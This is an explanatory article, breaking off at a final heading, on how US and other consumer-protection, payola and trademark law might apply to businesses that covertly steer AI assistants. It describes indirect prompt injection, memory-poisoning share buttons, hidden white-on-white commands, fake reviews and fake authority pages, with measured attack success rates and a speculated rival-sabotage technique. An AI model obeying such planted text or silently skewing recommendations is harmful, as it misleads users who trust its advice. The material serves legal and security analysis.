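# Endorsement, payola and deception law applied to AI assistants steered by embedded instructions

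## How outside text steers an AI assistant, and who is involved

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a program built on a language model that answers questions and recommends products, often after reading web pages. People ask assistants which accounting software to buy and which clinic to trust, so businesses have begun to write for them as they once wrote for search engines. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), and much of it is open and harmless. But some businesses covertly place text in a link, on a web page or in a review to make assistants recommend them, and the person who gets the recommendation does not find out. When such text is written as a command to the assistant, it is an embedded instruction. Security researchers call the use of these instructions "indirect prompt injection."

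No legislature wrote a statute for this practice, so courts and regulators would have to apply older rules on undisclosed endorsements, deceptive trade practices and payola (undisclosed payment to have something broadcast as if the station had chosen it freely). How those rules apply depends on who sent a message, who received it and who took money for it. For an AI assistant, the answers depend on how the text reached the assistant.

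### From question to recommendation

When someone asks ChatGPT for a good restaurant nearby, the software around the model sends it a longer text, called a prompt, that contains the question. The prompt can also include standing instructions from the provider (the company that runs the assistant), instructions from any business that has built its own service on the model, facts stored about the user, and the conversation so far.

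If a question calls for current information, ChatGPT rewrites it into one or more search queries and sends them to search companies. Stored facts about the user can affect these queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, and whose request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for good vegan restaurants in that city. After the first results, ChatGPT may send narrower queries. It then adds the retrieved text to the prompt and writes an answer, often with citations. OpenAI ranks results by "multiple factors" that it does not list, and it does not guarantee any site a place. To be eligible, a site only has to allow OpenAI's crawler.

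The stored facts are the assistant's saved memory, which holds facts and preferences for use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can save a detail at the user's request or on its own as useful context. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also built up memory from past chats without any request. Saved memories are kept separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what the assistant stored from it.

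Users can inspect and delete ChatGPT's saved memories, and a list of sources under an answer may show that a memory contributed to it. But OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor behind a response, and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers can leave things out. A user could therefore check both and still miss the memory that biased an answer.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

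Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send their own command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. The model may act on that line because it receives the line and the recruiter's request as the same kind of input. David C thinks it quite possible that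 nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

Providers instead try to train models to weigh instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers (businesses that build on the model), then those from users. Web pages, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It gives weight to instructions from "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and users. Documents and search results are not principals, and Claude should treat commands in them as facts to take into account.

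These are training targets that models do not always meet, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect its rules. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that defences inside the model give some protection but no guarantee, and proposes limiting what an assistant can do once it has read untrusted text. In one of its designs, the assistant fixes its list of actions before it opens anything from outside. An instruction planted in a calendar then cannot trigger a new action, but it could still change the wording of an email that the assistant was already going to send. This is a serious limit for product advice, where the wording is all the user gets.

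### Four cases

The same four situations serve as tests for each legal concept.

In the button case, a man reading a financial blog clicks a link marked "Summarize with AI". His assistant opens and gives him a decent summary. The link also contains a request that the assistant remember the blog as a trusted source on investing. A month later he asks where to put his savings, and the assistant gives the blog's view first. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, objected to such links because nothing in them indicates that they will write to the assistant's memory. Microsoft, whose security researchers studied these links, notes that the full address appears when the user hovers over the button and that the prompt appears in the assistant's input field. Few people read either. Any effect is limited to the person who clicked. Search Engine Land points out that the buttons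 do not retrain the model or change anyone's Google rankings.

In the hidden-text case, a mattress maker adds a line to its product page in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to rank its mattress first. A shopper's assistant reads the line while comparing products, but a shopper who opens the page sees only ordinary sales copy. In a second version, the maker's agency hides the line in a comment on a sleep forum that someone else runs. Embedded instructions can also have purposes other than selling; *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) records some that website owners wrote to expose bots filling in job applications.

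The button and the hidden line may contain the same instruction, but it reaches the model by different routes. A link to an assistant's website can include a prewritten prompt in its address, and clicking the link enters that prompt as the user's own message, so the seller's words carry the user's authority. The hidden line is inside a retrieved page, where the provider's published rules give it no authority. An assistant that follows the hidden line has broken those rules, while one that follows the button's prompt may have done what they require, since users do ask assistants to remember things.

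OpenAI partly addresses the problem of outside text in a user's message. If the user may not have noticed an instruction, the model should try to work out which part of the message came from elsewhere, treat that part as quoted text, and ask before doing anything with serious consequences. OpenAI's example is flagrant, an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for a social security number and forward it to a stranger. A request to remember a website looks much more like something the user might want, so it is presumably harder to catch.

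How text reaches an assistant does not determine how long it affects the assistant, because hidden text can also end up in memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported in August 2026 on a threat model from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs. In this model, an assistant stores a concealed line from a web page as a "fact" and uses it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

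The seeded-source case involves no instruction. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) describes the best-known example, a prank by BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain. He spent 20 minutes writing a post for his personal website that ranked the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, inventing a contest in South Dakota and putting himself first. Within 24 hours, he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact. There was presumably nothing else to find on the subject, so the prank is weak evidence about crowded markets. A seller there would need more than one page. A supplement company, for example, might commission five reviews on five seemingly unrelated websites. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that promotional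 text posted on discussion pages can also reach the answers of research agents, which are assistants that run many searches for one question. A rule against obeying web pages does not prevent any of this, because the assistant is only taking information from the pages, as it should.

In the paid-provider case, a hotel chain pays the provider, and the assistant puts the chain's hotels first when a user asks where to stay in Lisbon. The provider has sold the placement, and nobody has tricked the assistant. In the other three cases, the provider earns nothing from the placement and may count as a victim of it. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal of their own. In its example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should say that the free plan may well be enough.

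### What Microsoft found

The button case is known mainly from a study that Microsoft posted in February 2026. Its researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to write promotional material into an assistant's memory, and traced them to 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, recipe sites and marketing agencies. The summary at the top of the post gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, wrongly gives the figure as more than 50 companies rather than prompts.

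Every case involved a real business, including one that sold security products, rather than hackers or scammers. Many of the prompts were only requests to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source, while the most aggressive inserted whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools for adding such buttons to websites, including plugins and, in particular, a code package called CiteMET. Promoters call the tools a "growth hack" for building a presence in AI memory. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, a web page that sets out "The CiteMET Method", pitches the buttons to publishers and software companies that are losing visitors from Google.

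The study counted attempts but gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or, most importantly, how often a later recommendation changed. The post opens with a hypothetical story in which a finance chief commits millions to a fictitious cloud supplier after one such click. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

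The count also misses any button whose link was never sent by email, and the 50 distinct wordings could sit on a few dozen pages or on many thousands. Microsoft also sells email security and its own assistant, and it used the post to describe the protections in both. These points cast little doubt on the finding that ordinary companies were doing this with off-the-shelf tools, but experiments are needed to show how well it works.

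### Who is involved

The seller is the business that gains from the recommendation. It may write the text or hire an agency to write and place it. A tool seller supplies the button code or the plugin, sometimes for free, and may never learn which websites use it. Whether it is legally responsible for what they do is a separate question. The host site is the forum, review platform or blog that contains the text. The site's owner may not know the text is there, as with the comment on the sleep forum, or may be the seller.

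Microsoft points out that if a site's button gets an assistant to store the site as authoritative, the assistant may also trust the comments below the site's articles, where a stranger could have left an instruction.

The provider trains or chooses the model, writes the rules on whose instructions count, picks the search partners and designs the memory. Sometimes another company deploys the assistant, either under its own name, as a shop with a chatbot does, or for its own staff. OpenAI expects its models to comply when a shop tells them to steer customers towards its own products. Anthropic calls businesses that deploy its models operators, and under its usage policies they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms.

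An employer is in a similar position. Its administrators can switch off web search for staff, according to OpenAI's guidance for business accounts, and can also manage memory settings. The employer may also pay for a bad recommendation if an employee clicked the button and the company bought the software.

Several bodies of law might apply to these parties. In the United States the main one is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how that ban applies to endorsements and to undisclosed ties between advertisers and endorsers, and a separate FTC rule covers fake reviews. The payola provisions of the Communications Act govern secret payments in broadcasting. States have consumer protection statutes, and the federal Lanham Act lets competitors sue over false advertising. Laws elsewhere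 include the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and China's Advertising Law and Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Contract law and computer misuse statutes may also matter, particularly between a seller and a provider whose assistant it has manipulated.

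## Deception and unfairness when only a machine reads the message

Section 5 (15 U.S.C. § 45) does not list forbidden techniques, so it can cover practices that nobody foresaw. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds with separate tests, and the FTC can charge either or both. Each test depends on how a practice affects consumers, which makes it awkward to apply in the button and hidden-text cases, where the seller writes for a program and the consumer may never read the message.

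### The two tests

The deception test comes from the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a letter to Congress in which the agency drew general principles from its past cases. First, a business must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in some practice. Second, this must be likely to mislead a consumer who behaves reasonably in the situation. Third, it must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product. The FTC need not prove that the practice actually fooled anyone, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but it has lasted. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, relied on the same test in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026).

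Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994, as subsection 45(n). A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. These conditions follow the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. Under that statement, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health. A small loss to each of many people can qualify, but offended taste ordinarily does not. The balance of harms and benefits also includes the cost of a remedy. The FTC does not expect consumers to avoid injury by hiring experts to test every product before buying, even though they could in theory.

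Unfairness does not require a falsehood, which matters for memory entries that happen to be true.

Only the FTC enforces Section 5. But Gillis, Stacy and colleagues report in *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) that all fifty states have similar statutes, nearly all of which let consumers sue. They applied the unfairness test to a simulated lending algorithm and concluded that regulators have left basic questions open, including what counts as a substantial injury and when a person could reasonably have avoided it.

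### The argument that covert steering is deceptive

Applied to the mattress maker that hides a line of white text on its product page, the argument has five premises:

1. Placing the text is a practice.
2. Its effect reaches a consumer through the assistant.
3. The consumer gets a false idea of where the recommendation came from.
4. Where it came from matters to the consumer's choice.
5. The effect is attributable to whoever placed the text.

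The 1983 statement covers conduct as well as claims. This weakens an objection the maker could raise to the first premise, that it has only published a web page and that a line nobody can see makes no claim. The statement's examples include bait and switch, where a seller advertises something it does not mean to sell, and a case against Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose sales representatives misrepresented why they were contacting people. However, the FTC describes such conduct as "associated with a sales transaction", which fits a line on a product page better than a button on a blog that sells nothing itself. A blog that earns commission on the funds it recommends is probably close enough.

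The second premise is the hardest to defend, because no human sees the seller's words. In nearly all the FTC's examples, a person sees or hears something from the seller. An assistant is not a consumer, and Section 5 does not protect software from lies. On this view, the mattress maker has tricked a machine, and if anyone can complain, it is the company that runs the assistant.

The reply is that the test concerns what the consumer comes to believe, and the FTC did not specify how that belief must arise. A car dealer who winds back an odometer deceives the buyer without saying anything, because the buyer believes the mileage shown. A shopper similarly relies on the assistant's answer without seeing what the seller did to produce it. This seems right, but the odometer shows a false number, whereas the assistant may have put a good mattress first. If the answer contains no false statement about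 the mattress, the deception has to lie in the third premise, about where the recommendation came from.

In its 2016 statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, the FTC applied the test from its 1983 deception statement to advertising that looks like news or other independent content. Such an advertisement can be deceptive because it hides its commercial source, even if everything it says about the product is true. The FTC generally doesn't act against opinions, but under the 1983 statement it can act against one that misrepresents its own basis. A recommendation that looks like the result of a comparison misrepresents its basis if the seller dictated it.

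Someone must still show that users believe the assistant made its own comparison. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against Leonard Porter, which sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska. The agency's lawyers argued that buyers would think Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand, but they had no evidence of this, and the commissioners would not infer it from the goods themselves. A seller could likewise argue that everyone knows assistants read marketing copy, but a shopper who expects an assistant to read the copy does not necessarily expect it to follow the seller's instructions. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. Even so, a survey of what users expect would make the case much safer.

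The fourth premise is that the source of a recommendation matters to the shopper's choice. Mufarrige warned against demanding disclosure for its own sake, because drivers do not need to know how an engine works and buyers of many products may care less about privacy than about price or function. A seller could add that people want a good mattress and do not care how the assistant found it. But the 1983 statement lets the FTC infer materiality when a seller intended an implied claim, or when it knew or should have known that ordinary consumers would need the information it left out. The white lettering is evidence of this, since a maker that thought shoppers would not mind could have printed the line in black. The FTC also need not decide whether people are sensible to want recommendations that no seller has dictated, because it accepts consumers' preferences as they are.

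A seller can rebut the inference, for example by showing that no assistant ever followed the line. The FTC scrutinizes a proposed deception case more closely when the product is inexpensive, bought often and easy to judge, because sellers of such goods depend on repeat customers. Most people buy mattresses too rarely for this incentive to protect them.

The last premise is about responsibility. The maker wrote the line to get this result, so it is still responsible even though the assistant weighed many pages and wrote its own answer. The provider sold a system that sometimes obeys strangers against the provider's own published rules, and if that was careless, it is a reason to look at the provider as well. The assistant's role is a stronger objection when the question is proof, because the mattress might have come first anyway. Under the "likely to mislead" standard, the FTC would not have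 to trace each recommendation, but it would need evidence that lines of this kind tend to change answers.

### Hidden keyword tags

American courts have dealt with text written for machines before. Metatags are keywords in a web page's code that visitors do not see, and early search engines used them to identify the page's subject. In the late 1990s Brookfield, which sold a film database called MovieBuff, sued the video rental chain West Coast over its planned website at moviebuff.com, claiming trademark infringement and unfair competition under the Lanham Act.

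In *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corporation*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) held for the Ninth Circuit that Brookfield was likely to win, and ordered a preliminary injunction covering both the metatags and the address. People who reached West Coast's site through a search would probably realise whose site it was, but the court still found "initial interest confusion" because West Coast had used Brookfield's name to attract people looking for Brookfield. The State Bar of Michigan recounts the court's comparison with a video chain that puts a rival's name on a road sign leading to its own store. Drivers discover the truth when they arrive, but some rent a film there anyway.

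The Seventh Circuit took the same view in 2002, although it accepted that visitors could not see the tags and would be confused only briefly (Davis Wright Tremaine, *7th Circuit Finds Use of Competitor's Metatags Constitutes Trademark Infringement*, 2002). The IP Law Blog's *Metatags and Hidden Text* (2009) put hidden text on the page itself in the same category as metatags. So it was no defence that the text was invisible or that customers learned the truth before they paid. Similarly, under the FTC's rule on deception, a seller that makes first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

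Other courts and commentators were more sceptical. Schwimmer Legal's *Important EDNY Decision on Keywords and Metatags* (2007) describes a New York federal ruling that putting a rival's trademark in metatags was not a "use in commerce", though putting it on a page that customers could see might have been. Fordham IPLJ's *Metatags and Trademark Infringement* (2008) sets out the objection that searchers choose from a results page showing the names and descriptions of several sites, so a label they never see is unlikely to confuse them. King argued in *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corp* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*) that the court had found confusion where none existed. Meanwhile, search engines stopped relying on the tags.

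By 2011 the Ninth Circuit had changed its own approach. Network Automation had bought a rival software company's trademark as a search keyword to trigger its own advertisements. The court gave weight to how the advertisements were labelled and what surrounded them on the screen, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Standards for Keyword Advertising Trademark Cases*. It also stopped assuming that online shoppers take little care, as Schwimmer Legal noted. Yet it agreed that buying the keyword was a use in commerce, even though searchers don't see the purchase.

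These later doubts do little to help the mattress maker. Courts lost interest in metatags because the tags had stopped working and searchers could see a choice of named sites. A hidden line that works on an assistant does have an effect, and the shopper may see one recommendation with no label. *Brookfield* helps to answer the objection that no human reads the text, but it does not show that the maker infringed anything. Trademark law protects the goodwill in a name, and West Coast used another company's name, while the mattress maker promotes its own.

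### Adware and preinstalled software

The FTC's cases on adware (software that displays advertising, often without the user's informed consent) are closer, because they involve programs that changed what people saw as they browsed. In 2006 the agency charged Zango, formerly 180solutions, over a program that tracked people's browsing and opened pop-up advertisements. Distributors bundled it with free games, screensavers and other downloads. By the FTC's count, it had reached American computers more than 70 million times and displayed 6.9 billion pop-ups. The FTC alleged that Zango deceived consumers by not adequately disclosing the adware, and acted unfairly by installing it without proper consent and making it hard to find and remove. Zango gave up $3 million and agreed to get express consent in future.

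The "Summarize with AI" button is a similar bundle. The reader of the financial blog asks for a summary and also gets a memory entry he did not ask for. The blog's publisher can argue that the reader could have read the prompt, but that defence is weak under the 1983 statement, because fine print may not cure a misleading impression if reasonable people do not read it. Zango is also relevant to who is responsible. The FTC held the company to account for how its program got onto people's computers, even though third parties distributed it.

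From August 2014, Lenovo itself preinstalled a program called VisualDiscovery, made by Superfish, on laptops it sold in the United States. When a user hovered over a product picture on a shopping site, the program showed advertisements for similar goods from Superfish's retail partners. To do this on encrypted sites, it intercepted traffic between the browser and the website and replaced the sites' security certificates with its own, in an insecure way that exposed users to attackers. The FTC and 32 states settled with Lenovo in 2017. The FTC charged that Lenovo deceptively failed to disclose that the program would intercept communications with websites, and that the preinstallation and the poor security were unfair.

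The commissioners disagreed about the advertising. Terrell McSweeny wanted a further deception charge over Lenovo's failure to disclose the pop-ups and their effect on browsing. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair, thought the advertisements might irritate people but did not make the laptop unfit for ordinary use, so Lenovo had no duty to mention them. On her view, an undisclosed change that only steers people towards certain products may not be deceptive if the seller has made no claim that the silence makes false. A lawyer for the financial blog would rely on this view. The best reply is that the button's label makes such a claim, because it describes what the button will do but omits the part that serves the blog. An invisible line on a mattress page has no label, so the FTC would have to argue that the assistant's answer implies an independent comparison.

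Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theories. The cases show what the agency was willing to charge, but they are not precedent.

### Is a true memory entry unfair?

Even if the financial blog is reliable and the entry in the reader's saved memory describes it fairly, the way the entry got there may still be deceptive, because the button hid its second purpose. Whether the practice is also unfair depends mostly on injury.

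Even an accurate entry can cost people money by making the assistant favour one source over others. Suppose 10,000 people click, and one in twenty later puts $20,000 into a fund the blog likes, which charges 0.8 percentage points a year more than an equally good fund the assistant would otherwise have suggested. Each of those 500 people loses about $160 a year, for a total of $80,000 a year. If the blog recommends the cheaper fund, though, the same entry does no financial harm and may do some good.

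A changed preference with no loss of money, health or time would probably not meet the statute's injury requirement. One could argue that the interference is itself the injury, because someone else has altered the tool a person uses to make choices. The 1980 unfairness statement gives this some support, since the FTC wrote that it usually acts against sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". But that phrase comes from its explanation of why consumers sometimes cannot protect themselves, and the statute lists injury separately.

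The other conditions favour the reader. A person who wants a summary has no reason to hover over the link or read the prompt before it runs, and by the time he looks through his saved memories he may have acted on the advice. The benefits are also slight. Some readers would like their assistant to remember a good blog, but the blog could ask them with a second button marked "Remember this site". The covert version adds only memory entries for people who would have declined or never thought about it.

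So planting a true entry is not automatically unfair. The case for unfairness is strong where the advice concerns savings or medical treatment and many people click, but weak for a recipe site. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI tool generated reviews. Mufarrige explained that the unfairness charge had not alleged enough facts to show likely injury and had ignored the tool's benefits. An unfairness complaint about memory entries would face the same requirements, and Microsoft's count of promotional prompts does not show what losses they caused.

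### The tests on the four cases

Deception is the simpler charge for the button because the seller makes a visible offer to a human audience and leaves out something the reader would want to know. An unfairness charge adds to the case mainly when the entry steers expensive or risky decisions.

The hidden-text case depends more heavily on the five-premise argument, because the seller makes no visible offer to the shopper that could be incomplete. If the hidden line works, the argument is sound, though a court that requires a statement to a human could reject it. The seller's position is weaker if it hides the line in a comment on someone else's sleep forum, because the assistant may treat the line as part of an independent discussion. An unfairness claim is also plausible. A shopper cannot avoid text that she cannot see on a page she may never open, and white-on-white commands have no obvious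 benefit for anyone but the seller. Her financial loss is the difference between the mattress she bought and the one she would have bought, which is real but hard to measure.

The supplement company that commissions five seemingly independent reviews has a much weaker defence. People can read those pages, and the false impression of independence can mislead them as well as the assistant. The FTC could bring a deception case even if no AI system had ever visited the sites. The assistant widens the audience and may make the false impression more convincing, because five citations look like five opinions. The user would also have difficulty avoiding the harm, which matters for unfairness, because checking the sources would only reassure her.

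When a hotel chain pays the provider to rank it higher, the provider knows about the payment and writes the answer or controls the system that writes it. Consumers read that answer themselves, so there is no dispute over whether the message reached them. An answer that looks like a neutral comparison but conceals the payment misleads people about its source in the way the 2016 statement describes. A clear label would fix that, though it would not excuse false claims about the hotels. An unfairness claim adds little unless users lose money and a label alone would not let them avoid the loss.

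### Where open optimization stops

Most GEO raises none of these problems. Advertisers have long written for whoever decides what the public sees. A mattress maker may likewise state the dimensions plainly, answer common questions, publish its test results and arrange the page so that software can find them, even if its only aim is to get an assistant to pick up the page.

Whether people can see a text is, on its own, a poor test of whether it is deceptive or unfair. Websites carry much accurate information that only machines read, such as product codes and stock levels. Even in *Brookfield*, the court let West Coast put the ordinary phrase "Movie Buff", with a space, in its metatags. Samson, in *Brookfield Communications Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corp*, also notes a later case, *Designer Skin*, in which a reseller could name a brand in its tags because it sold the brand's products.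 Whether the text contains an instruction can't be the test either, because the supplement company's fake reviews contain none.

A better test is whether the seller depends on the user not knowing what it did. A shopper who learns that an assistant favoured a mattress because its maker published clear test results has no reason to discount the advice. She would have a reason if she learned that the maker had ordered the assistant to rank the mattress first, or had written all five of the reviews it cited. The FTC's test, whether people have a false belief that matters to their choice, gives much the same result. This approach also allows for ordinary bias, since shoppers expect a maker's own page to praise its mattress and aren't misled when an assistant quotes the praise as the maker's.

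The case is difficult when the maker uses plain black type at the foot of the product page to ask AI assistants to recommend the mattress. Any visitor can read the request, but a shopper who asks her assistant never visits the page. If the assistant obeys, she gets the same unexplained recommendation as she would have from hidden white text. The FTC's treatment of fine print suggests that a disclosure does little to prevent deception if the affected person will not see it. But an open request is weaker evidence that the maker meant to deceive anyone, and without that intent the FTC cannot rely on some of its most useful presumptions.

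## Whether the steering works and whether users notice

To call the mattress maker's hidden line deceptive, the FTC would need evidence that such lines tend to change what assistants recommend and that shoppers would care. Researchers have tested both points. Their results would support a case against fake reviews more strongly than one against hidden commands, though most of the tests used models released before mid-2026.

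### How common the practice is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, reports the largest count of embedded instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They added pages from two other sources, reviewed the matches and confirmed 15,387 instances. Most were attempts to disrupt automated readers, protect content or expose bots. Only 1,521 were meant to manipulate a reputation, for example by promoting a product, demanding a citation or insisting on a positive review. These appeared on 1,257 pages across 139 hosts, or about one page for every million addresses searched.

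About 87% of the instances were invisible to visitors. The most common styling trick was the mattress maker's method of setting text in nearly the same colour as its background. Only 1.4% of the instances came from users' contributions, such as forum comments, so the sleep forum version of the hidden-text case seems to be rare.

These counts are minimums. A search for known phrases misses instructions in unusual wording or other languages, and it would probably miss a polite request for assistants to rank a mattress first. The crawl also misses instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

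Planted articles appear to be far more common. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a single paid network in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then followed the publishing accounts and their clients' names to other accounts on three content platforms. They attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts, about 300 times the number of reputation-manipulating instructions in the worldwide search. Among articles for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists of products grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

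The researchers bought two of the articles and inferred from titles and posting patterns that the others were paid for. A human checker agreed with their labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles, so the total is approximate.

### Commands and false evidence

The worldwide search also included a test of 100 of the instructions it found, in which 13 models summarised the pages, each supplied in four formats. Small open models followed the instructions 8% of the time when they received plain text, the highest rate for any group. Closed-source models, the kind behind most commercial assistants, followed them in 0.6% of trials across all formats. However, many of the instructions had nothing to do with selling, and the models were writing summaries rather than making recommendations.

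Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested the recommendations of 13 models available in May 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They asked each model 44 questions they had written about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model received real search results, with fake material replacing either the top result or the top three. An attempt succeeded if the final answer recommended the brand that the fake material promoted.

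The table gives the average success rates, and applies them to 10,000 such questions spread evenly across the models.

| Planted material | Results replaced | Average success | Steered answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command to the assistant | 1 | 0.3% | 30 |
| Hidden statement posing as evidence | 1 | 2.4% | 240 |
| Fake authoritative source | 1 | 14.2% | 1,420 |
| Fake consensus among separate sources | 3 | 24.8% | 2,480 |
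| Fake authority, with other pages citing it | 3 | 37.2% | 3,720 |

The hidden command worked twice in 572 attempts, both times on Gemini models. Fake consensus and fake authority with citations had an advantage because they used three planted results, but even a single fake authority did far better than a single hidden command.

All these figures assume that the search engine returns the planted pages. If it returned them for only one question in twenty, fake consensus would steer 124 answers in 10,000, and the hidden command would steer one or two. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted brand, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 73% of the fake-consensus trials. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the tested models, also judged the answers, but a Claude model gave the same verdicts on a sample.

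In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, fake consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. The supplement company therefore gains by making its five reviews appear to come from five different sources.

This narrows the legal problem. The most effective methods resemble fake reviews and fake expert opinions, which existing rules address because people can read them too. The hidden command requires a newer legal argument, and it rarely worked in this test. A seller accused of using one could cite the 0.3% figure to argue that the command was unlikely to mislead anyone.

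An experiment from July 2026 also found that claims work better than commands. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on requests for restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. Their software edited one page among the search results, read the model's new ranking and tried again, up to 20 times. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. With unedited pages, it never came first in 160 runs. In the visible text of a page, ranking claims and ready-made lists succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, and commands in 2 of 12.

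Sonnet 5 was harder to steer. Across the full range of techniques, the software succeeded in 26% of trials on that model and never on the first attempt. When the researchers replayed the successful edits in new sessions, the business kept first place 58% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 94% on Haiku 4.5. The 124 trials covered only eight combinations of question and model, and the edited page was always among the results. Still, the trials suggest that a model's resistance to a single planted page is a poor predictor of its resistance to a seller who keeps adjusting the text.

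Evidence from working assistants is more recent but less conclusive. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues put shopping questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Accounts in the paid network had written at least 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that named the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages must be genuine coverage. Answers to a separate set of questions, put to eight of the assistants, named the network's clients 52% of the time and leading brands outside the network 68% of the time.

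These figures do not show how often the assistants would have named the clients anyway. The wording of some answers is better evidence that the steering worked. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client that the network had promoted in 1,185 articles, and 51 of the 98 references behind the answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Wenxin very likely got the phrase from the network's articles.

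### When a command helps and when it backfires

The 0.3% success rate for hidden commands comes from attempts to promote unfamiliar brands. A command may do more for a product that already has a chance of being recommended, as Paeng (2026) found with wireless earbuds in *The Injection Paradox*. Paeng gave seven models 40 Korean-language documents about nine brands and asked for recommendations. Four documents covered earbuds from Edifier, a lesser-known brand, and Paeng added a command to one of them.

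The command raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini placed the Edifier earbuds in its top two from 17% to 40%. On GPT-5.4, a command in a lengthened document raised the rate from 24% to 82%. A mattress maker with a real product and some genuine reviews is in a similar position to Edifier, so it could not safely rely on the 0.3% figure in its defence.

On Claude Opus 4.6 the same kind of command backfired. The earbuds' top-two rate fell from 54% to 8%, and to zero in 50 trials when Paeng added exaggerated praise and other promotional material. Removing the edited document left the rate at 28%, so the model appeared to penalise the whole brand, including its three unaltered documents. Other brands took Edifier's place, but the model never refused to answer or gave an open warning in these trials.

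Asking the model to check for manipulation did not solve the problem. When Paeng required a verdict on each document, Opus 4.6 identified the command every time and usually wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, but it put Edifier in its top two in only 4% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also penalised the brand, while Claude Haiku 4.5's recommendations barely changed. The effect was weaker for better-known brands, and on Opus 4.6 the fall for Samsung's earbuds was too small to be statistically reliable.

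A company could therefore damage a competitor by planting text that appears to promote that competitor. Paeng supplied the documents directly and did not try this on a live search service, so the attack is possible but has not been demonstrated. The possibility still weakens the inference that the company praised in a hidden line must have written it. A rival would have trouble editing the mattress maker's own product page but could leave a comment on the sleep forum, as anyone can.

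### Instructions that enter memory

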